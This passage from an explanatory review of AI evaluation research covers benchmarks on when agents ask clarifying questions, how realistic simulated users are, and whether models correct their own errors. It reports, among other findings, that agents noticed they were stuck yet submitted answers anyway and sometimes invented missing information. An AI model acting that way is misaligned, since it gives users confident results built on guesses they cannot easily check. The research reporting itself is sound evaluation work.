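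The paper's appendix has a longer list of ten models, including newer ones. GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the coding tasks and 27% of the database tasks. Its Ask-F1 over both sets was 53%, the highest of the ten. Claude Opus 4.7 solved slightly more tasks than its predecessor (27% against 24% overall) but had a slightly lower Ask-F1 (42% against 44%). Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, had the highest precision at 62%, but it found only 29% of the blockers and solved none of the coding tasks.

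Here too, the model sometimes noticed a problem without asking about it. Trinh and colleagues classified database failures where the agent pursued the wrong aim or invented information. In runs without the asking tool, Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway in 45% of these failures. In runs with the tool, the share was still 40%. Each percentage is based on only 20 failures, so they differ by one case.

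### Complete requests as controls

Every HiL-Bench task contains blockers, so the benchmark's scores don't measure whether an agent would also ask needless questions when a request is complete. As in the dinner example, the test needs complete requests as controls.

The most common simple measure, the ask rate, is the share of runs in which the agent asks anything. In a test with 100 incomplete requests and 100 complete ones, an agent that asks about all the incomplete requests and none of the complete ones has an ask rate of 50%. An agent that asks about all the complete requests and none of the incomplete ones also has an ask rate of 50%, and one that tosses a coin each time has a rate of about 50%. Judgement accuracy, the share of requests on which the agent correctly asks or correctly proceeds, is 100% for the first agent, 0% for the second and about 50% for the third.

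*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports judgement accuracy on IN3, a set of incomplete and complete requests. The small model Qwen3-4B scored 65.7% before training and 84.0% after training with the paper's method, which rewards questions according to how much the answers improve the result. The trained model was fairly good at judging when to ask, but its questions recovered only 67.6% of the missing details, weighted by importance, because it either didn't ask about the rest or didn't get an answer.

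In their example, an agent is choosing between two flights with the same airline and different arrival times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but wouldn't help, because only the arrival deadline affects the choice. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) tests this distinction with a benchmark of 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers. Optimisation software works out which missing facts would change the best plan, and the tasks also include similarly worded facts that wouldn't. Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't, so they were poor at telling which facts they needed.

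How often a model asks for clarification also depends heavily on the set-up. In Ji and colleagues' tests, the same OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs with OpenAI's Codex harness and 10.5% with another harness, OpenCode. They suspect Codex makes asking a more obvious option. Pu and colleagues changed only a note about the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the note described a supervisor waiting to help, and 124 when it described a busy executive.

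Two tests built from the same material can give different results. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash asked for clarification in 87%, 79% and 32% of runs on their altered office tasks. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, ran the same three models on a selection of those tasks and got 52%, 23% and 0%. The models rank in the same order, but the rates differ too much to treat any of them as a fixed property of the model.

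A low ask rate may not be a fault, either. On LHAW's software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for clarification in only 11% of runs, but it had the highest success rate of the models tested when none of them could ask. Many of the task variants were benign or divergent, so an agent could often use the code to work out what the request left out.

The ask rate doesn't measure when a model asks. Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing information themselves at fixed points in a run. On the tool-use tasks, an agent that learned the true goal a tenth of the way through had a pass@3 of 0.78, compared with 0.40 if it never learned it. Learning the goal seven tenths of the way through no longer helped. Supplying missing inputs, such as which data source to use, still helped until about halfway. In their office-task runs, GPT-5.2 asked its first question on average 43% of the way through and Claude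 at 50%, which is late to correct a misunderstanding about the goal.

### Ambiguous to whom?

All these scores require the tester to know which requests are incomplete, but that arguably depends on what the reader already knows. A colleague who has booked the team's dinner every month knows that "Friday" means the last Friday and that eight people always come, but a new assistant doesn't. If the tester accepts only a clarifying question as correct, an agent that made a sensible inference may lose marks.

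The benchmarks partly support this objection. LHAW's benign variants omit words from the original task, yet agents succeed every time. Its labels also depend on the agents used in the trials, and a later model might work out something that those agents could not. HiL-Bench's check that models fail its tasks without asking questions likewise depends on its reference models. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their answer key may occasionally give no credit for a defensible action.

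*MIRA-Math* (Al Bateh and Saab, 2026) avoids the problem by using mathematics. The benchmark generates 2,310 complete problems, each with one correct answer, and hides exactly one necessary fact from each. An item is valid if exactly one answer fits the information with the hidden fact and more than one fits without it. For instance, a problem might give the rule for a sequence and its first term but leave out the second term, which the rule needs. Background knowledge can't supply that number, so whether the problem is incomplete doesn't depend on who reads it.

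The model can ask for the fact in its own words. A second model, which holds only that fact, hands it over if the request matches and otherwise declines. A program then checks the final answer, so the tester can separate a failure to get the fact from a failure to use it. These are the results when the prompt contained no worked examples:

| Model | Never got the missing fact | Got it, wrong answer | Correct answer |
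|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 38.5% | 49.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 18.7% | 7.5% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.0% | 11.1% | 68.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 57.4% | 3.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best of these models at getting the missing fact, but Gemma and GPT-5.1 solved far more problems. Scoring only the final answers would have ranked Gemini below both, even though they were worse at asking.

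MIRA-Math answers the objection for requests with missing facts, but its problems are artificial. Since every problem lacks a fact, the benchmark tests whether a model can work out what to ask for more than whether it notices that it should ask. The method also doesn't work for a word with two readings, such as "Friday", because no calculation can settle whether the assistant should ask which one the user means.

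## Scoring the questions a model asks and the simulated users who answer

An assistant that notices a gap in a request still has to decide whether to ask about it, what to ask, when to stop asking and how to use the reply. With the dinner request, one agent might ask "This Friday or next?" and then ask about cuisine, seating and wine. Another might ask only about the date, hear "next Friday" and book this Friday anyway. HiL-Bench's Ask-F1 would lower the first agent's score for its irrelevant questions, but not the second agent's for the wrong booking. To detect both errors, a test has to score the whole conversation, including the result.

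Many models answer ambiguous questions when they should ask for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models typically answered more than 95% of questions, even though they could recognise ambiguity when asked to judge it. Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5% of ambiguous questions.

### How RegretBench scores a conversation

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduced RegretBench, which contains 6,664 ambiguous requests from three existing datasets. Most are factual questions, such as who the main actors are in *Red Dust*, the title of more than one film. The rest are product searches. Ta and colleagues dropped questions with one dominant reading, such as what Neymar is known for, because asking "Which Neymar?" would be odd.

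For each request, the benchmark stores a list of possible intents (here, one per film) and the distinctions that separate them, such as release year. One of the intents is the user's hidden intent. The model sees only the request and can ask up to five questions in its own words. Software maps each question to the closest stored distinction, so "When did it come out?" would count as asking about the year. If nothing matches, the question counts as unsupported. GPT-5 Nano, acting as the simulated user, then replies according to the hidden intent.

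The reward for a conversation is

$$R = U - C - P$$

where $U$ is 1 if the model's final answer matches the hidden intent and 0 if it doesn't. $C$ is the interaction cost, a fixed price for each token the model writes. $P$ adds up penalties for events such as unsupported questions, questions asked after the intent is already clear, and failing to commit to an answer. It also includes penalties for uncertain or off-topic replies from the user, which aren't always the model's fault.

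Regret is the reward a model loses compared with a reference planner, a program that chooses its questions directly from the stored distinctions. Some requests offer more to gain from asking than others, so Ta and colleagues also normalise it:

$$\text{normalised regret} = \frac{R_{\text{planner}} - R_{\text{model}}}{R_{\text{planner}} - R_{\text{guess}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{guess}}$ is the best average reward a model can get by answering immediately. Suppose "Friday" has two equally likely readings, so guessing earns 0.50. If the planner earns 0.95 and a model earns 0.80, the model's regret is 0.15. Its normalised regret is 0.15/(0.95 − 0.50), or 0.33, which means it lost a third of what asking could have gained. A score of 0 means the model matches the planner, 1 means it does no better than guessing, and anything above 1 means it does worse.

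These are some of the results on the factual questions, with a cooperative simulated user:

| Model | Found the intent | Questions asked | Cost | Penalties | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.140 | 0.041 | 0.659 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.113 | 0.021 | 0.658 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (reasoning off) | 75.4% | 1.16 | 0.103 | 0.026 | 0.624 | 0.64 |
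| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.219 | 0.137 | 0.439 | 0.97 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the intent almost equally often, but Llama asked nearly twice as many questions and incurred more than six times the penalties. Llama's normalised regret was 0.97, so under these penalties its questions left it hardly better off than guessing. Even Gemini missed more than half of the possible gain from asking.

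Raw regret provides little information beyond the reward. A model's regret and reward add up to the planner's average reward, which is about 0.996 for GPT-4.1 and nearly the same for the other models in the table, so both measures rank the models almost identically. An average that close to 1 also means the planner loses almost no reward by asking questions. A model has to work out the right distinction and put it into words the software recognises, so it probably can't reach zero regret.

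### What a question costs

The price of a token is a choice, and it affects which model comes out on top. Because the reward is a simple subtraction, anyone can recalculate it at other prices, assuming that the models would behave the same way:

| Model | Free | Half price | Published price | Double price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.798 | 0.728 | 0.659 | 0.519 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.772 | 0.715 | 0.658 | 0.545 |
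| DeepSeek V4 Flash (reasoning off) | 0.727 | 0.676 | 0.624 | 0.521 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.658 | 0.548 | 0.439 | 0.219 |

Gemini and GPT-4.1 tie at the published penalty per word. Gemini leads when the penalty is lower because it finds the user's intent more often. GPT-4.1 leads when the penalty is higher, and DeepSeek also scores slightly higher than Gemini when the penalty is doubled. As with penalties for wrong answers, no single word penalty suits every use, and Ta and colleagues acknowledge that high-stakes uses may call for extra confirmation.

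The formula also penalizes length rather than the number of questions. K2-Think V2 asked about twice as many questions as Llama 4 Scout but received a penalty about 21 times as large, which left it with a reward of −4.2 even though it found the intent 74% of the time. The formula ignores the user's effort, so "Which year?" gets the same penalty as an equally short question that sends the user searching through old emails.

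The ranking also depends on how the simulated user behaves. Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick both scored about 0.565 with a cooperative user. With a vague user, Qwen fell to 0.433 and Llama only to 0.529. With a user who sometimes contradicted themselves, Qwen scored 0.400 and Llama 0.490.

### Late questions and questions the user can't answer

RegretBench's conversations are short, so they don't test whether a question comes too late in a long task. Gulati and colleagues tested timing and found that learning the goal late in a tool-use task no longer helped. Their results on software repairs don't fit their abstract, which extends this finding to every type of missing information. Agents that learned the true goal nine tenths of the way through the expected length of a repair had a pass@3 of 0.71, compared with 0.46 for agents that never learned it. Late information about inputs and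 constraints also helped. This may be because an agent can rewrite a patch near the end, whereas some other actions are hard to undo.

A late answer can still waste work. On office tasks, Gulati and colleagues counted the actions an agent took before the answer arrived that a fully informed agent hadn't taken. These made up 0% of actions when the answer came a tenth of the way through and 21.7% when it came nine tenths of the way through. This is an upper limit on the waste, since some of those actions helped the agent explore.

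Agents can also stop asking too soon. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports that training improved models' questions by about 50 points when the number of questions was fixed. When the trained models could choose when to stop, they got fewer questions answered than with the fixed number and failed to recover some of the information.

A well-timed question is still useless if the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this using software bug reports with information removed. They call a question answerable if the original report contains the answer and the shortened one doesn't. A user asked to "share the stack trace" can copy it from the screen, but answering "What is the middleware execution order?" requires knowledge of the program's internals. As models asked more questions, the share that were answerable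 fell and the success rate levelled off.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Clariti, to ask questions that are answerable, relevant to the repair, specific to the report and not already answered in it. A separate coding agent received the replies and attempted 250 repairs:

| Source of questions | Questions per task | Answerable | Repairs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 22.4% |
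| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 36.9% | 35.6% |
| Clariti | 3.0 | 37.3% | 36.8% |
| Clariti trained without the answerability reward | 2.5 | 34.1% | 24.4% |
| Full report supplied, no questions | – | – | 41.6% |

Clariti matched GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions, mainly by asking more often about error messages. The role of answerability is less clear. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude from the fourth row that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's context. But removing the answerability reward lowered the answerable share by only three points while success fell by twelve, and an early version of Clariti had a higher answerable share (38.2%) but solved just 24.2% of the repairs. Something else about the questions must have changed too. The original report is also an imperfect guide to what users know, because a real user could run a command and report the result.

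### From a good question to a good answer

After the user replies, the model still has to use the information. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on conversations about company finances. Before training, the models almost never asked about ambiguous questions. Afterwards, they correctly chose to ask about 68% and 71% of them, respectively. But when they made the right choice, their final answers were correct only 28% and 18% of the time.

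Su and Healey blame the models' handling of the reply. However, their measure can't fully separate that from asking the wrong question, because a model gets credit for choosing to ask even if its question is wrong and the simulated user answers only "irrelevant". MIRA-Math does separate the two failures, and there too some models often got the missing fact and still answered wrongly.

Newer models have similar trouble with longer tasks. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) used a language model to rewrite the instructions for 74 browser tasks in the words of different users, such as a retired person or a manager with a deadline. The nine agents tested, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met 69% of the requirements on average with the original wording and 44% with the rewritten requests. The agents asked 609 questions, and only 24% were about a requirement the user had left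 out. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question wasn't enough to recover the points it lost. In 60% of the cases that lost points, the agent had acted on what the user said and still got a requirement wrong.

Users may find such errors harder to catch when the model has asked a clarifying question. In an experiment with people, *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that participants whose assistant had asked clarifying questions spent less time checking its response and were more willing to use it unchanged. They were also more likely to leave in a mistake if it concerned something the assistant had asked about. A sensible question seems to make people trust the answer more, whether or not the model used their reply correctly. RegretBench's reward has no term for this effect.

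### How simulated users differ from people

Most of these results depend on a simulated user, which can change the task. In 11% of the cases that lost points in PersonaCUABench, the simulated user had asked the agent to stop, for instance to confirm a price before sending an offer. The agent obeyed, and the original checker counted the task as failed.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines how closely simulated users resemble people. The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in τ-bench's 165 airline and retail tasks, with three people attempting each task. They then ran 31 language models as simulated customers on the same tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

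Their fidelity index averages six scores out of 100. Four compare behaviour: communication style, how much information users give and when, how they express doubt or seek clarification, and how they react when things go wrong. The fifth compares how often the agent succeeds, and the sixth compares users' ratings of the agent. For each measure of behaviour, if the simulator's value is $M$ and the human value is $H$, the score is

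$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H} \times 100.$$

For example, GPT-4o used a polite expression in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives a score of about 48. The highest-scoring simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0 on the full index. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

The simulators were generally too helpful. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In one task, a person returning an air purifier gave a name and postcode, couldn't identify the order when asked, and took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote in full sentences and finished in three. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, and its success rate was higher with most simulators, reaching 77.8%. This bias matters especially for tests of clarification, because the agent has nothing to ask if a simulated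 user volunteers every detail.

Simulators also rated the agent more generously than people did. On average, GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall performance, although it was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether the errors are the same for everyone. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups, and gave each person four of 18 τ-bench retail tasks. The agent was always GPT-4o. In a separate check on all 115 retail tasks, changing only the simulated user, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

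In this study, the direction of the bias depended on the difficulty of the task. The researchers grouped tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs. On tasks where it failed all five, it succeeded with US participants 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it succeeded in three of five, or 60%, its success rate with US participants was only 39.0%. Simulation therefore made hard tasks look harder than they were and moderate tasks look easier. Some of the first effect may come from how the tasks were chosen. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), so another set of simulated runs would probably have produced some successes in that group too.

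The differences between groups of people don't have this problem, because everyone drew from the same tasks:

| US participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

Success rates differed most among participants aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), though the second group had only 22 people. Among participants aged 18 to 34, success rates didn't differ significantly between countries. The simulated results still matched Indian participants less closely (an average gap of 18.9 points) than young speakers of Standard American English (13.0 points).

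Simulated and human conversations also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the human ones. Users usually caused the failures in human conversations, often through a misunderstanding or by following only part of the instructions. A developer who saw only simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's execution errors and too little on helping confused customers.

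The human results are an imperfect standard, however, because participants in both studies were acting out someone else's problem. A person returning their own air purifier might take more care over the details. Both studies also cover only customer service, and newer models have since overtaken the simulators they tested. Better models may not solve the problem, though, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that more capable models weren't reliably more faithful simulators outside OpenAI's GPT series.

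### What simulation is still good for, and how to improve it

Simulated users are still useful for quick, repeatable comparisons of many agents. They also allow experiments that would be hard to run with people. RegretBench, for example, replays the same request with a cooperative, a vague and a contradictory user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the ranking holds. Using several simulators guards against the quirks of any one model, but not against faults they share, such as excessive politeness.

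The easiest repair for an unrealistic simulated user is a better prompt. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and the fidelity index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with a narrower instruction to limit politeness, which reduced the gap for some of the groups that simulation had represented worst.

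Another approach is to train simulators on real conversations. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that swaps the roles in 384,000 existing conversations, so that a model learns to write the user's side. The resulting simulator, UserLM-8B, scored only 62.0 on the fidelity index and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Agents succeeded less often with it than with people, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute to its difficulty following the role rather than to greater realism.

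Developers also need to tell whether a repair has worked. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares the full range of behaviour in real and simulated users, since a simulator could match the average customer without ever being unusually terse or angry. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) adds measures of how varied an agent's tool use is and how many distinct failures a simulator uncovers. Its automatic realism score checks whether a simulated user's messages fit its assigned profile, goal and knowledge, but messages could fit all three without sounding much like a person.

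These checks can miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal, approving broken work or favouring one agent. They then ran adapted versions of four existing sets of checks. The best two caught six of the faults, VISTA's caught five, and those from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* caught none. None of the four caught favouritism, even though it changed the agents' ranking. The result for *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* doesn't invalidate its comparison between simulators and people, because its index measures average behaviour, which may barely change when an individual user pursues the wrong goal.

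The researchers' own checks caught all ten faults, though they designed the checks with these faults in mind. The checks test whether a simulator ranks agents correctly, whether its simulated users collectively behave like real ones, and whether each simulated user keeps to the goals, constraints and character of the person it represents. The researchers applied them to six simulators using 351 real sessions in 23 languages, and no simulator came first on all three tests. A simulator from an earlier benchmark, SimulatorArena, ranked agents best, while the researchers' own simulator was the most faithful to real users.

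## Testing whether a model corrects its own errors

An agent that has added up eight €26 menus as €198 doesn't need new information, such as a user's reply, to fix the total. It has to recheck its work, notice the mistake and correct it without introducing errors into the parts that were right.

Researchers use "self-correction" for three set-ups that give very different results. In intrinsic self-correction, the tester asks the model to review and revise a finished answer without outside help. In revision after outside feedback, the model also gets evidence, such as a failed software test or a message from the restaurant that the bill comes to €208. A model can also correct itself while reasoning, by writing "€198, no, 8 × 26 is 208" before it answers. Correction during reasoning leaves no first answer to score, so testers measure it by planting errors in the reasoning.

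### Counting what revision fixes and what it breaks

To measure intrinsic self-correction, a tester scores the model's answers before and after it reviews them. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) sorts the questions into four groups: right both times, wrong both times, wrong then right, and right then wrong. Any change in accuracy comes from the last two groups.

The fix rate $f$ is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the break rate $b$ is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If $a$ is the initial accuracy, then

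$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)f - ab.$$

Suppose that $f$ is 30% and $b$ is 5%. A model that starts with 800 of 1,000 answers right fixes 60 of its 200 wrong answers and breaks 40 of its right ones, so its accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. A model that starts with 900 right fixes only 30 and breaks 45, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%. The break-even point is

$$a = \frac{f}{f+b} = \frac{0.30}{0.35} \approx 86\%.$$

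The same skill at revising therefore helps a weaker model but harms a stronger one. According to *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, this especially affects reasoning models, because they already answer most questions correctly, and changing even a small share of those answers to wrong ones can cancel out the errors they fix.

If both rates stayed the same from round to round, repeated revision would move accuracy toward the break-even point. The model that starts at 80% would go to 82% and then 83.3%, the one that starts at 90% would go to 88.5% and then 87.5%, and both would settle at about 86%. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) describes work by Liu and Meng that models repeated revision this way. Real rates may well change between rounds, since an error that survives one review is probably harder to spot in the next.

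The two rates don't show why answers changed. Some would have changed even if the model had simply answered the question again, because its responses vary between runs.

### Early gains and the answer key

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a model write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it, up to four times. Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, scores rose by about 20 points on average. Mathematics scores hardly changed. GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the mathematics solutions was that everything looked good. Mathematics gains exceeded 5 points when an outside source told the model whether its current answer was wrong.

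The 20-point average also mixes different kinds of score. In the dialogue task, GPT-4 scored 25.4% before revision and 74.6% after, but these percentages show how often judges preferred each version over the other. The 49-point gain therefore can't be compared with a rise in accuracy.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced several reported gains from self-correction to the design of the tests. Two methods, RCI and Reflexion, had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. The model therefore never revised a correct first answer, so the break rate (the share of correct answers that revision makes wrong) was zero and accuracy could only stay the same or rise. Huang and colleagues repeated the tests with and without the key, allowing up to two rounds of revision. One of the tests was CommonSenseQA, which uses multiple-choice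 questions to measure everyday reasoning.

| Model | Test | First answer | Revised, key decides when to stop | Revised twice, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

When an evaluation uses the answer key to choose which answers to revise, even random guessing looks like self-correction. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a program that replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option would fix half of the errors in two rounds. This would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%.

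The drop to 41.8% may be partly due to the prompt, since asking a model to find problems with its answer implies that there are some. But when a more neutral prompt said that the answer could be correct or incorrect, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K still fell from 91.5% to 90.0%, and Llama 2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5%.

Huang and colleagues found a different flaw in one of the Self-Refine tasks, which asked for text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly tell the model to use all of them, but the feedback step checked for missing ones. Adding the requirement to the first prompt raised coverage from 53.0% to 81.8% before any revision, and revision then lowered it to 75.1%. The apparent self-correction had come mostly from giving the model a requirement that the first prompt hadn't made clear.

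The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) reached a similar but less sweeping conclusion. It found no earlier work in which models improved their answers on general tasks using only feedback they were prompted to give themselves. Models did improve with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale training in self-correction, or on unusually suitable tasks, such as those whose answers split into parts the model can check separately.

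### Which tasks benefit from a second look

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) revisited the question with five newer models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. One of their tests was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which the model has to set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. Other tests included BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

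They report the four outcomes as shares of all questions, and the fix and break rates below follow from those shares. The Gemini model is Gemini 3 Pro in the first two tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the third.

| Test | Model | Before | After | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| SAT | DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 68% | 0.5% |
| SAT | Gemini Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
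| BBEH, open answers | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.8% | 31.9% | 14% | 24% |
| BBEH, open answers | DeepSeek V3.1 | 35.3% | 47.0% | 22% | 7% |
| BBEH, open answers | Gemini Pro | 80.9% | 82.3% | 9% | 0.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5% | 20.0% | 17% | 63% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini Pro | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

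The SAT results show good self-correction because the models fixed most of their wrong answers and kept almost all of their right ones.

Accuracy also rose on Humanity's Last Exam, but this gain is much less encouraging, because Claude Haiku came out slightly ahead only by having so few right answers to lose. After revision it was right on 23% of the questions it had first got right and 12% of those it had first got wrong. It looks as if the model was mostly guessing both times. The break-even point at these rates is about 14%, so a model that started with 20% right would have lost accuracy. Stav and colleagues note that no more than 13.25% of answers in any of these tests went from right to wrong, but that is a share of all questions, so it can be low even when the break rate is high if most first answers are wrong.

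Their finer analysis of BBEH supports the idea that checkable tasks benefit most from revision. Two language models rated each subtask on how easily a solver could verify an answer and how much reasoning was needed. The gain from revision rose with both ratings, with rank correlations of 0.65 for verifiability and 0.54 for reasoning. On subtasks that scored low on both, such as recommending a film, revision didn't help or made results worse.

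When no answer is clearly correct, a model can change its answer just because it was asked to revise it. In Codenames, a word game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. None of the other models did worse after revising their clues.

### Planting an error in the model's own text

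A model's natural errors are hard to use for testing self-correction. A strong model makes few of them, two models rarely make the same ones, and a failure to fix an error may simply reflect missing knowledge. Testers can avoid some of these problems by planting an error. They write the opening of the model's answer with a mistake in it, have the model continue as if it had written the opening, and then check whether the final answer is right.

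Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, adds a comparison that separates not knowing from not checking. The same wrong text appears either in the model's own answer or in the user's message. For example, the question might be "What is 1 + 1?", followed by "The answer is 3." If the model puts the user right but lets its own "3" stand, it can't be short of arithmetic. Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and measures it as

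$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after an error in its own text}}{\text{accuracy after the same error from the user}}.$$

A model that recovers from 20% of its "own" errors and 80% of the user's has a blind spot of 75%.

The benchmark has three datasets. SCLI5 contains 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with an answer that is off by one or the wrong way round. GSM8K-SC contains 1,313 school mathematics problems with errors that GPT-4.1 wrote into the solutions. PRM800K-SC has 448 mathematics problems with genuine mistakes from solutions that language models had written. These are the average accuracies for models without special training in long reasoning:

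| Dataset | Error in the model's own text | Same error from the user | Own text, with "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

Across 14 such models, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, while "But" and "However" reduced it by less. Two closed models that allowed this kind of test had smaller but still large blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

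Tsui attributes the blind spot to ordinary training examples, which show polished answers and hardly ever show a writer correcting a mistake. In five common datasets for training chat models, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large collections of reasoning models' output, the typical example contained 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections cut its blind spot by 76.0%, even though over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics.

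Tsui also found a pattern in models' activations that tracks whether text belongs to the user or to the model. Pushing Llama 3.1 8B's activations towards the "user" side raised its accuracy on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, about halfway to the 65.2% it reached when the error actually came from the user. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations in that direction, so it must work in some other way.

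A model can pass the user version without correcting anything, because it starts a fresh reply and can ignore the wrong answer and solve the problem from the beginning. In the other version, the model continues its own reply, which already contains the error. Some of the gap may come from this difference, and Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate it from the effect of whether the error is presented as the user's or the model's.

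Every item also contains an error, so the benchmark cannot measure a break rate. A model that discarded whatever it had just written when it saw "Wait" would do well here and badly in ordinary use. A planted-error test needs some correct solutions as controls, just as a clarification test needs some complete requests. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) includes 80 error-free tasks among its 440 for this reason.

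### A second planted-error study, and reasoning models

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They had each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution to a problem from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Llama 3.1 405B then inserted an error, such as "15" for "1.5" or division instead of multiplication, and the original model finished the solution.

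| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, planted error | MATH-500, no error | MATH-500, planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

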